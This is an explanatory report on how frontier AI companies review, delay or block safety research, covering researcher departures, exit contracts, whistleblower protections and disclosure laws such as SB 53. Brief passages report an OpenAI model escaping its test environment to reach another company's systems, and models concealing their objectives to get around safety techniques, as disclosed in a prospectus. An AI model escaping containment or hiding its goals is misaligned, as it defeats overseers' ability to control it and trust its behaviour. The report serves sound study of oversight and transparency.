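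Readers in 2020 had no reason to suspect that Google had influenced the paper, because the workshop version lists only three authors, two from the nonprofit Partnership on AI and one from Berkeley. Reuters could not determine why Google's researchers got no credit. A later version, *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021), adds two authors, Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon. According to a footnote, earlier versions had withheld their names "by determination of their employer". The footnote does not name the employer or give its reasons, but together with the Reuters story it points clearly to Google.

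Leaving out the Google employees' names may have misled readers more than any other change to this paper. Readers who know that Google staff helped write a paper about recommendation systems can check whether it omits Google's products. In 2020 the paper appeared to come from a nonprofit and a university, so few readers would have thought to check.

The 2021 version restored the two authors but not YouTube. It also has a new sentence, in which the authors suggest that recommenders cause fewer problems where users make their intentions clear, as they do with search engines. There is no evidence that Google inserted this sentence late in the process, though a suspicious reader might think so because the company runs the best-known search engine. The point is sensible, and any of the five authors could have made it.

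### Blocked papers

The best-known attempt to stop a paper came in late 2020, when Google told the authors to withdraw "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" or remove the names of Google employees. Timnit Gebru had written the paper with Mitchell, the linguist Emily Bender and others. They argued that ever-larger language models harm the environment, absorb prejudices from the web text they learn from, and produce fluent writing that people mistake for a sign of understanding.

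Google and Gebru disagree about why the paper had to be withdrawn. Jeff Dean told staff that the authors had shared it for review only a day before the conference's deadline, when Google required two weeks. He also complained that it neglected recent work on reducing the harms it described by making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru said that management ordered the withdrawal and gave the authors no real opportunity to discuss the criticisms or revise the paper. If the authors did submit the paper late for review, Google had good reason to be annoyed with them and perhaps to ask the conference for more time. But neither the late submission nor the missing citations explains very well why they had to withdraw the paper, since academic conferences normally let authors revise their work between acceptance and publication.

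They also disagree about whether Gebru resigned or Google fired her. Gebru asked Google to tell her who had objected to the paper and exactly what they had said. She wrote that if Google didn't meet this and other conditions, she and the company could agree on a date for her to leave. Google treated this as a resignation. Insurance Journal reported that Google said it had expedited the resignation, which at least concedes that the company chose the date. Reuters could not determine whether the paper had gone through the "sensitive topics" review, so the dispute is better evidence of what managers were willing to do than of how that review worked.

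The paper came out anyway, in March 2021. It lists Gebru as an author, and Mitchell under the pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Readers can judge whether it neglects the research that Dean mentioned, but they can't judge the reviewers' comments because Google has not published them in full.

In a later case, reported by The New York Times in 2023, Google's reviewers asked for substantial changes to a paper by El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a university professor who also worked part-time at Google. The paper used mathematical theorems to argue that the largest AI models are especially vulnerable to attack and carry unusual privacy risks. El Mhamdi refused to make the changes and released the paper through the École Polytechnique, a French university, instead. Google's approval was conditional, but for an author who believes the changes would be wrong, that has much the same effect as a ban.

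This is weaker evidence than the paper on recommendations, because there is no draft showing the reviewers' requests. "Substantial changes" might mean that Google wanted the conclusion toned down, or that a reviewer had found a gap in a proof. El Mhamdi left Google in 2023 and gave research censorship as one of the reasons. That suggests El Mhamdi took the requests seriously, but it doesn't show what they were.

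A blocked paper should be the hardest change to detect, because there is no text to examine. These two cases became public because Gebru had co-authors outside Google and was willing to fight the company in public, and El Mhamdi had a university that could release the work. A junior researcher who wants to keep their job and whose co-authors all work at the same company has neither option.

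## What do researchers who left say about publishing?

After El Mhamdi, at least three other researchers left frontier AI companies and gave publishing rules as a reason: Miles Brundage (OpenAI, October 2024), Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind, March 2025) and Tom Cunningham (OpenAI, September 2025). Brundage and Carlini explained their reasons publicly. Cunningham wrote a farewell message to colleagues, which outsiders know only through press reports. None of these accounts names a paper that the company blocked.

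### Two signed accounts

Brundage wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewers examined its output from so many angles, that it was "hard for me to publish on all the topics that are important to me". He had spent more than six years at the company, first as a research scientist, then as head of policy research, and finally as senior adviser for AGI readiness. His teams started OpenAI's program of external red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its flaws, and led work on the company's first several system cards.

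This complaint is about the combined burden of review. Lawyers, policy staff and communications staff may each have a sensible objection to a draft, but answering all of them may take the author longer than the paper is worth. Brundage helped write OpenAI's publication rules and thought some constraints were reasonable, though he did not always agree with the company's stance.

Publishing was only one of his reasons for leaving. He also wanted to be less biased about OpenAI, and he thought people were right to question policy ideas from companies with money at stake. He felt he had done much of what he set out to do there, and wrote that it was hard to say which reason mattered most. Lighter review might not have kept him, because people would still have had reason to question a policy paper by an OpenAI employee.

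The topics Brundage had in mind included regulation, the economic effects of AI and competition between countries. He thought that some policy research is better done outside companies, and that this is probably less often true of safety and security work. The difference makes sense, because a paper on how governments should regulate OpenAI is more awkward for the company than most papers on how to monitor an AI agent. His account is therefore better evidence about policy research than about technical safety research. He also described no particular edit or delay, which left OpenAI little to rebut.

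Fortune (2024) connected his departure with an earlier episode in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly criticized Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-authoring a safety paper that implicitly criticized OpenAI. Toner was not on the staff, so this was not publication review. But employees who heard about it could reasonably have concluded that Altman would not welcome similar criticism from them.

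Carlini, a security and privacy researcher, had worked at Google for seven years. He wrote on March 5, 2025, that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" since he joined. He blamed the leaders of DeepMind, which had absorbed his original group, Google Brain, but said his day-to-day managers had supported him in every way possible. He believed research on security flaws should be open by default, and the leaders disagreed. Unlike his 2021 email, which was about lawyers changing words in one paper, this complaint was about getting papers published at all.

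If Carlini is right that his papers appeared only because he forced them through, they show what a determined and well-known researcher could publish and are a poor guide to what DeepMind's process normally allowed. Most of the papers that review prevented would be other people's, or ones he never found the energy to push. He did not explain which rules he had ignored or how anyone at Google had responded.

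It's also hard to tell how serious Carlini thought the problem was. He called it a privilege to be able to quit a fantastic job over something he found "mildly annoying", but he also wrote that he could no longer do his most important work effectively. The first remark may just be polite understatement. His colleagues received a much longer version, with suggestions for improving the process, so Google has a more detailed account than the public. Carlini saw no compelling public interest in the specifics. That seems too generous to Google, given how many outsiders rely on its security research.

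Carlini moved to Anthropic mainly because he could influence the design of leading models before their release, so his choice was not a verdict on the two companies' reviewers. He had also considered starting a security nonprofit and, briefly, applying for university jobs, either of which would probably have given him more freedom to publish. He committed to only one year at Anthropic and advised readers never to trust a company completely. Anthropic had also given him assurances that, he acknowledged, other researchers might not get. His praise is good evidence of what Anthropic promised a prominent recruit, but he had not yet seen how its reviewers would handle a draft.

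### Complaints from unnamed staff

Less than a month later, the Financial Times published a story about DeepMind's embargo and stricter approvals, in which scientists described two kinds of blocked work. According to the blogger Berkowitz's summary, DeepMind had stopped one paper that compared Gemini unfavorably with OpenAI's GPT-4 and another that revealed vulnerabilities in ChatGPT. ITdaily wrote that the reported motive for blocking work on other companies' flaws was to avoid appearing "hostile".

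DeepMind answered that it follows a policy of responsible disclosure (also called coordinated disclosure) when it finds security flaws. Both sides' accounts of the ChatGPT paper could therefore be true. A paper waiting for another company to fix a flaw can look blocked to its authors, especially if nobody has given them a date. Checking this would require knowing when DeepMind told OpenAI about the vulnerabilities and whether the paper later appeared.

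The policy doesn't apply to the comparison with GPT-4, since there was no security flaw to fix. DeepMind could have had scientific objections to that paper, for example if the tests used an outdated version of Gemini. But without the draft or the reviewers' comments, outsiders can't judge whether the paper had any such problem.

It is a little surprising that DeepMind would block both papers, since a company that cared only about making its product look good should have been glad to publish flaws in ChatGPT. Perhaps managers worried that OpenAI would respond by publishing flaws in Gemini. This is speculation, but if every company reasoned this way, none would publish much about its rivals' weaknesses, even though these companies employ many of the people best able to find them.

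This evidence is weaker than Carlini's account because the scientists are anonymous and the summaries leave unclear how many papers they meant. Berkowitz mentioned one of each kind, while Sherwood News and ITdaily described whole categories of research. The evidence is stronger in that the Financial Times spoke to seven people. Their complaint that approval had become harder matches what Carlini had written under his own name, though the match would count for less if he was one of the seven.

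One of the anonymous scientists called being unable to publish a "career killer", and ITdaily reported that some people had left DeepMind for that reason. Others seem to have been unhappy about a broader shift from research to products. A former engineer told Fortune (2026) that people who joined before 2023 had expected a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Gemini product teams also had better access to resources than research teams. A scientist without enough computing power will publish less even if reviewers approve every draft, so not all the frustration about publishing at DeepMind is evidence about review.

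Cunningham's case also became public through unnamed sources. WIRED reported in December 2025 that he had left his job as an economist on OpenAI's economic research team. According to eWeek's summary of WIRED's report, his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. Landymore writes in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* that four sources told WIRED at least two members of the team had quit in frustration over the company's caution about publishing.

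Some retellings made the complaint stronger than the words attributed to Cunningham. Landymore wrote, in paraphrase, that the team had been acting like its employer's "propaganda arm", and the headline accused OpenAI of hiding the truth. Cunningham was not necessarily accusing anyone of dishonesty, because a team that does advocacy can publish only accurate findings and still mislead people by leaving out the unwelcome ones.

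Soon after Cunningham left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, addressed the concerns in a Slack message. Kwon wrote that the company should talk about hard subjects, but he thought people expected it "to take agency for the outcomes" because it was "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world". He wanted it to "build solutions" as well as publish research on such subjects.

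This is harmless if it means that OpenAI publishes a finding about job losses and also tries to help the people affected, but worrying if a finding has to wait until the company has a solution. Jeff Dean's complaint that Gebru's paper dwelt on harms without discussing remedies raises the same problem. In safety research, the most important result is sometimes that nobody knows how to fix something. If the researchers in the invented monitor example had to solve the 14 misses before reporting them, customers might rely on the monitor for months without knowing about its failures.

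OpenAI denied suppressing research, and its spokesperson said the team studied where AI might cause disruption as well as where it brought benefits. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, the company's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, reported to its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, who is known for political damage control. That reporting line makes the complaint more plausible because it gives the team's managers a reason to care about publicity, but it doesn't show that Lehane changed or stopped a paper.

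An economist who had worked with OpenAI also told WIRED anonymously that the company increasingly published work that glorified its own technology. The reports that Landymore found suspiciously positive included a September 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT, which Chatterji led. Cunningham had co-authored research on the same subject, according to his METR staff biography, so he was probably in a good position to judge the team's work. He now works for METR on measuring what AI systems can do.

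This was economic research, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI reviews papers on the ways its models fail. The complaint about it is also not fully independent of Brundage's, because the economics team had been part of his AGI readiness group until shortly before he left, when he wrote that it would move under Chatterji. Both OpenAI complaints came from people who studied AI's effects on society. They strengthen each other as evidence about that kind of work, but neither came from a researcher whose main job was technical safety.

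### Departures over risk

A different group of researchers left in the autumn of 2026 because they thought their employers' work was dangerous or wrong. Jacob Coxon had researched how to train AI models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He announced his resignation on September 7, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Coxon thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were racing to build powerful AI first because they trusted no rival to do it as responsibly.

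Coxon's complaint, as Nolan reported it, was about what the companies were building, not about a paper that reviewers had changed or stopped. The same seems to be true of two departures from Google DeepMind that became public a week later. Kanchwala (2026), in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, reported that Bilal Chughtai feared AI progress was outpacing alignment research, and that Josh Engels thought advanced systems could cause serious harm within five years. CNA's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026) treated their warnings as part of growing public alarm that Coxon had helped to start. In October, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left DeepMind over Google's military work, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026).

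News stories often group complaints about publishing with other complaints from researchers who left. Landymore's article about Cunningham, for example, also mentions William Saunders, who quit OpenAI because he thought it was putting "newer, shinier products" ahead of safety, and Steven Adler, who criticized its approach to risk after leaving. These complaints may be more serious than Cunningham's, but counting them as evidence of censorship would greatly overstate how many researchers said they left over publishing.

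The two kinds of complaint can be connected, since a researcher might resign over risk partly because the company would not let anyone publish evidence of it. Nothing in the reports about Coxon, Chughtai or Engels suggests that this happened to them.

### Researchers who stayed

Some current employees speak bluntly in public. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that its staff earnestly believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that current techniques can push AI models toward behaving better but can't be relied on to align them. Nolan noted that Marks was speaking in a personal capacity.

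These posts are good evidence that Anthropic does not forbid its safety staff to express alarm, but much weaker evidence about how it reviews papers. A company could let employees post their opinions and still cut specific results from a risk report. Anthropic's leaders also warn about AI, so Hubinger's opinion may have caused the company less trouble than an unexpected, unflattering test result about Claude would. Staff at other companies have spoken out too, though often in groups. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

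*GDM Interp Progress Updates*, by Nanda, Conmy and colleagues, collects informal reports from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In one of them, the team announced negative results for sparse autoencoders, which are tools meant to separate a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. The team had spent a good deal of effort on these tools, and said it was giving them lower priority after disappointing results on practical tasks.

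DeepMind's safety researchers can publish a result that makes their own earlier work look less promising. Such negative results save other researchers from repeating the same mistakes. But this result did not make Gemini look worse than a rival, which was reportedly the problem with the blocked comparison. Both cases are consistent with DeepMind being much more careful about research that reflects badly on its products than about disappointing scientific results, but two cases are too few to establish that pattern.

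Signed accounts by current staff of how a particular paper was reviewed are much harder to find than resignation posts. The closest examples are general. Chris Olah described how Anthropic weighs the benefits and risks of each release, and the OpenAI researcher who hoped the alignment blog would be a "lower-friction home" implied that other channels had more friction. Neither said whether reviewers had improved a draft or cleared it quickly. Even if an employee wrote that review was quick and helpful, skeptical readers would wonder whether the company had approved that statement too, so a company with a good process has trouble proving it through its own staff.

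Current staff who criticize their employers usually stay anonymous. In November 2026, two DeepMind employees talked to The Washington Post about contract terms that forbid staff to criticize the company. One argued that speaking out is often the only way the public learns about harms from AI. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) repeats another comment, that even an unenforceable clause serves "to basically intimidate people". Dozens of colleagues had joined an internal discussion of the subject, so others shared the two employees' concern. The two were complaining about limits on criticizing Google in public, and they may have had no trouble with publication review.

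### Who speaks on the way out

The number of resignation posts is a poor measure of how often review causes harm, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company employs 200 safety researchers and its reviewers have seriously damaged papers by 20 of them. If one in ten of those 20 quits and writes about it, the public reads two complaints. Now suppose reviewers have seriously damaged papers by 100 of the 200, but only one in fifty of those researchers quits and writes about it, because the rest worry about contracts and future jobs. The public again reads two complaints, although the problem is five times as common.

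The two posts may still make review look worse than it is for a typical paper. But in both cases, the problem rate is far higher than the 1 percent you would get by dividing two complaints by 200 people.

The people who do speak also tend to soften what they say. Researchers who leave a company usually stay in the industry and have reasons to remain on good terms with people there. When Brundage resigned, he still hoped to publish a paper with OpenAI about levels of AI capability. Carlini went to another frontier AI company, and Cunningham went to an evaluator that depends on companies for some of its access to models. Liguori told the BBC that she had decided to ignore a contract term that in principle barred her from criticizing Google for life. A more cautious colleague with the same contract might have said nothing publicly.

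Seniority could bias the accounts in either direction. Brundage and Carlini had reputations that made it easier to find other work and to argue with reviewers, so their accounts may understate the restrictions junior colleagues face. But prominent researchers also attract more press attention, which gives a company more reason to check their drafts closely. The legal and communications departments might barely look at a junior researcher's paper on an obscure flaw.

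The named researchers who gave publishing as a reason for leaving are also unrepresentative in what they studied, which was mostly policy, economics, security and privacy. Perhaps reviewers are more lenient with alignment papers, since those papers often discuss future systems and don't embarrass a current product. But alignment researchers may also have reasons for leaving that seem far more urgent to them. Someone who resigns because they believe AI could kill everyone is unlikely to say much about publication review when they announce it, so some researchers who left over risk may have had complaints about publishing that they didn't mention.

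It is difficult to compare companies by their resignations. Nolan noted that Anthropic had largely avoided the kind of public criticism that former staff had directed at OpenAI, and none of the best-known complaints about publishing comes from someone who left Anthropic. Anthropic's review may be lighter, but its staff may also believe more strongly in the company's mission and forgive edits that would have angered them elsewhere.

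The accounts also go out of date quickly. Brundage described OpenAI in 2024, and the company opened its alignment blog only after both he and Cunningham had left. Carlini described DeepMind as it was in early 2025. That spring, according to Fortune, DeepMind said it was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to outside research. Only people who stayed at DeepMind, or who left more recently, can say whether researchers there now find it easier to publish.

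## What do contracts and laws forbid, require and protect?

Contracts like the one Sofia Liguori decided to ignore limit what researchers can say even when they aren't trying to publish. But a few laws either protect people who report dangers or require companies to publish certain documents.

### Exit agreements

A confidentiality clause forbids employees from sharing a company's non-public information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids them from criticizing the company, even if every fact they rely on is public. Suppose the researcher who built the hypothetical monitor leaves after the paper is published. The confidentiality clause would stop the researcher from disclosing any misses that reviewers had cut from the paper. The non-disparagement agreement would stop the researcher from telling customers not to rely on the monitor, although any other reader of the paper could do so.

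In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement whose existence they weren't allowed to acknowledge. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, had a stake worth nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

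Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and hadn't known about it. Piper then reported that similar terms appeared in company documents from 2023 that carried Altman's signature. The signature doesn't prove that he knew, because chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements, except where it had made the same promise in return, and it dropped the clause from its standard exit papers.

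Altman may well be right that nobody lost any equity, but a threat of this size can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. The scarcity of public criticism from former OpenAI staff before May 2024 is therefore weak evidence of what they thought. Confidentiality clauses still applied after the reversal, so a former employee could call OpenAI's safety work poor but couldn't publish the internal test results that might prove it.

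Some of Anthropic's departure agreements, like OpenAI's, included non-disparagement clauses. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged this on LessWrong in July 2024. He said the company was removing the clauses and would not enforce the old ones against anyone raising safety concerns. Google's staff were still complaining about their non-disparagement clauses in November 2026.

### A letter and a dismissal

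In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." The signatories objected that broad secrecy terms in their contracts kept them from speaking up about risks. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the dangers the signatories feared did not involve breaking the law.

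They asked companies for four commitments. The first was not to use contracts to forbid criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by withholding money people had earned. The second was to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. The third was to let staff voice these concerns publicly as long as trade secrets stayed protected. The fourth was not to retaliate against someone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

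The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept. An employee could decide too early that the other channels had failed, or could in good faith publish details of a weapons test that help someone build a weapon. But without it, a company could run a complaints process, change nothing, and keep the evidence secret. OpenAI agreed in its reply that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous hotline, which meets part of the second request but not the fourth.

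Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal shows how confidentiality rules can apply to a safety document long before anyone submits it for publication. Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much more capable than people. The company fired him in April 2024, reportedly for leaking information. In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel that June, he said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures AGI would need, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He said he had first checked it for sensitive material, and that sharing ideas this way was normal at OpenAI at the time. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

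Aschenbrenner also believed he had lost his job partly because of a different memo he had shared with board members, in which he warned that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his separation, and that the company disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work.

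Outsiders can't settle this without the document, and even with it they might disagree about whether a planning date is a secret. OpenAI had already said publicly that it wanted to solve superalignment within four years, so the three researchers probably learned little from the date. But a company can't let each employee decide which plans are harmless to share. Either way, the case gave other staff a reason to ask permission before showing a draft to an outside scientist. Sharing drafts this way is one of the ordinary ways researchers find their mistakes. The safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 were also in a dispute about sharing information.

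### Who can report a danger?

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has protected some AI company employees since January 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), developers may not adopt or enforce any policy or contract that prevents these employees from disclosing information they have reasonable cause to believe shows activities that pose a catastrophic risk or violations of the law. The law protects staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it covers many safety researchers but perhaps not an economist or a product engineer who discovers a problem.

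SB 53 sets a high threshold for danger. The text of the act, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as expert-level help with a weapon or a model evading its developer's control. Sayidali and colleagues criticize this threshold as much narrower than the one in federal proposals, but their description leaves out the other route to protection, which is reporting a violation of the act. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a researcher who reasonably believed that reviewers had made a system card misleading on that subject would seem to be protected when reporting it.

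But SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with the power to investigate. It does not protect reports to journalists or the public. If reviewers cut the monitor's 14 misses from a paper, the researcher might be able to send the original to the attorney general but could not rely on SB 53 after posting it online. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the attorney general will publish anonymized, aggregated information about them each year. This may show how many employees complained, but probably not what a particular company left out.

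MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act lost its whistleblower protections before it was final. However, Sayidali and colleagues write that states' general whistleblower laws mostly protect only reports of legal violations, and they single out New York as the exception. A researcher there may therefore have some protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law, even without a clause written for AI.

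No federal statute specifically protects AI company staff. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It's unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who saw the danger beforehand and warned a government agency.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect anyone who discloses a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades, and courts haven't required a catastrophe for a disclosure to be protected. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always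 passes, and extended them to contractors. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, includes its own version of these protections.

These were still proposals in mid-September, when Congress lacked consensus, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Coxon's resignation had motivated senators of both parties to begin work on another safety bill. Congress could also weaken existing protection. A House draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would override state AI laws for three years, possibly including parts of SB 53, depending on the final wording.

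Even with a good statute, retaliation would be hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denied. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case, and that employees who stay will notice.

Staff can avoid most of these difficulties by expressing an opinion and revealing nothing confidential, as the signers of the July 2026 letter on slowing automated AI development did. They reported no test results, so the letter falls outside publication review. Companies would also find it hard to punish more than a thousand signers at once. The public learned from the letter what many insiders wanted, but it couldn't replace the evidence that had persuaded them.

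### What must companies publish?

Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* (2025) calls SB 53 the first comprehensive attempt in the United States to require safety and transparency reporting for the most powerful AI systems. The law's main duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* emphasizes that the framework must also cover risks from models the company uses only internally.

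When one of these companies releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. The report must summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. The company sends summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use of its models to the state's Office of Emergency Services in confidence, so the public may never see them.

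A company may redact these documents only where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. It may not redact information to protect its reputation or because it fears losing a lawsuit, so if a required document included the monitor's 14 misses, a lawyer couldn't remove them to avoid bad press.

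SB 53 requires summaries, so a company's lawyer might not have to describe what was left out. If the first draft of a summary says that the monitor "missed some attempts", nobody has redacted the exact number, because it was never in the document. The duty to describe redactions therefore seems to have little effect on what companies choose to leave out while writing. It also doesn't apply to research papers, or to harms that fall short of a catastrophe. The rule that companies must keep unredacted text for five years could still help a future investigator, who could compare it with the public version, much as Reuters compared drafts at Google.

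New York's rules will be similar. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the final amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires safety plans, transparency reports and notice of serious incidents within 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The redaction rule also appears to follow California's, allowing redactions on the same grounds and requiring companies to explain them. For a company with billions in revenue, the fine matters less than the embarrassment of a public finding that it broke the law.

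Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, companies tell the regulator more than they tell the public. The Code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while Meta refused. Signatories send a detailed report on each of the most capable models to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for general-purpose AI, and may redact it only where national security law requires. They publish a summarized version only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce serious risks. From that version they may remove material that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, which is a broader category than trade secrets. Unlike California law, the Code does not require companies to tell readers what they removed and why.

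A European official can check whether a company's public summary is fair, but an outside scientist can't. In California, the scientist can at least see that something was redacted, but the state doesn't automatically receive the full text. A rule that gave officials the full text and showed the public where redactions were made would be better than either.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro report

Before these laws, companies had mostly made voluntary promises. In 2023, Google and other companies told the White House that they would publish safety reports for all significant new public models, and in 2024 Google signed similar commitments at a summit in Seoul. On March 25, 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a safety report.

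Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model was an "experimental" release and that Google had already done safety testing. She said the company would publish a model card, its name for a system card, when the model became generally available. Google posted a short card on April 16, about three weeks after the release. Experts told TechCrunch that it was sparse and didn't mention the company's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for severe risks. Google published a fuller version, with results under that framework, on April 28.

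In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honoring them. The two sides disagreed largely over what counts as a release, since people had been able to use the model for weeks. The commitments had some effect, because Google did publish and critics had a standard to hold it to. But Google could decide when the deadline had arrived. Nobody has shown that publication review caused the delay, and Google may have given the paperwork a lower priority than the launch.

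SB 53 would make this harder to repeat. A developer must publish its report before or when it makes a model available to others, whatever it calls the release. The act exempts access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company might argue that opening an experimental version to millions of people counts as evaluation, though a court would probably be skeptical.

### How liability shapes wording

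Disclosure laws can also get a company into legal trouble for what it publishes. SB 53 forbids any frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Larger developers also may not misstate whether they are following their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that are made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

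Suppose a draft system card claims, "Our monitor reliably detects sabotage." A lawyer who knows that the monitor missed 14 of 100 planted attempts can't leave that in. The company could instead report the misses and say it doesn't know how the monitor would do against a more capable model. But then someone has to confirm the number and check it again whenever the monitor changes, and a plaintiff could quote the admission in court. Deleting the claim is quicker and carries less risk. A rule against false claims can therefore lead companies to publish documents that are accurate but less useful to readers because they contain fewer claims.

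This is an inference from lawyers' incentives, and no public document shows a company deleting a safety claim because of SB 53. The good-faith exemption should reduce the temptation to delete claims, since it protects honest and careful estimates that turn out to be wrong. Removing the monitor's failures from the card while still stating that it guards a product may also make that statement misleading. A cautious lawyer might then prefer to remove all mention of the monitor, unless the required summary has to cover it.

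Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks, created a similar incentive. A finding that a model had crossed a danger threshold would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the company rewrote the policy in February 2026 partly because this had given it an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been reached. Similarly, the prospect of a lawsuit can plausibly discourage a company from describing a danger.

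The difference between a false statement and silence is especially clear in securities law. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under the main federal rule against securities fraud over a pure omission, in which a company says nothing on a subject. They can sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. Silence is therefore often the safer choice in a research paper or blog post. But investors can also sue if a prospectus, the document a company gives them before selling them shares, leaves out facts that the law requires.

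In October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, part of a filing called an S-1. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in the filing's roughly 300. The company warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also disclosed that its models increasingly perform its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behavior could undermine that work. Some models had become better at getting around safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

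These are serious admissions, and the last one matters to anyone reading the company's system cards, which depend on those measurements. Warnings in a prospectus also protect the company, because investors who lose money will find it harder to claim they weren't warned. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI risk closely, was much less impressed than Nolan. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he complained that the filing plays down the danger "quite a lot" by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. Nolan and Mowshowitz were probably judging the filing by different standards. It is startling compared with other companies' prospectuses, but mild compared with what Evan Hubinger has said publicly about the danger.

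Once a company's shares trade publicly, its lawyers have a new reason to compare each safety report with what the company has told investors. If a system card sounds much more confident or much more alarmed than the prospectus, a shareholder's lawyer can use one to challenge the other. Companies will therefore probably use the same careful phrases in both documents, though this is again an inference. A technical safety overview written in those phrases could be accurate but give readers little idea of how worried its authors are.

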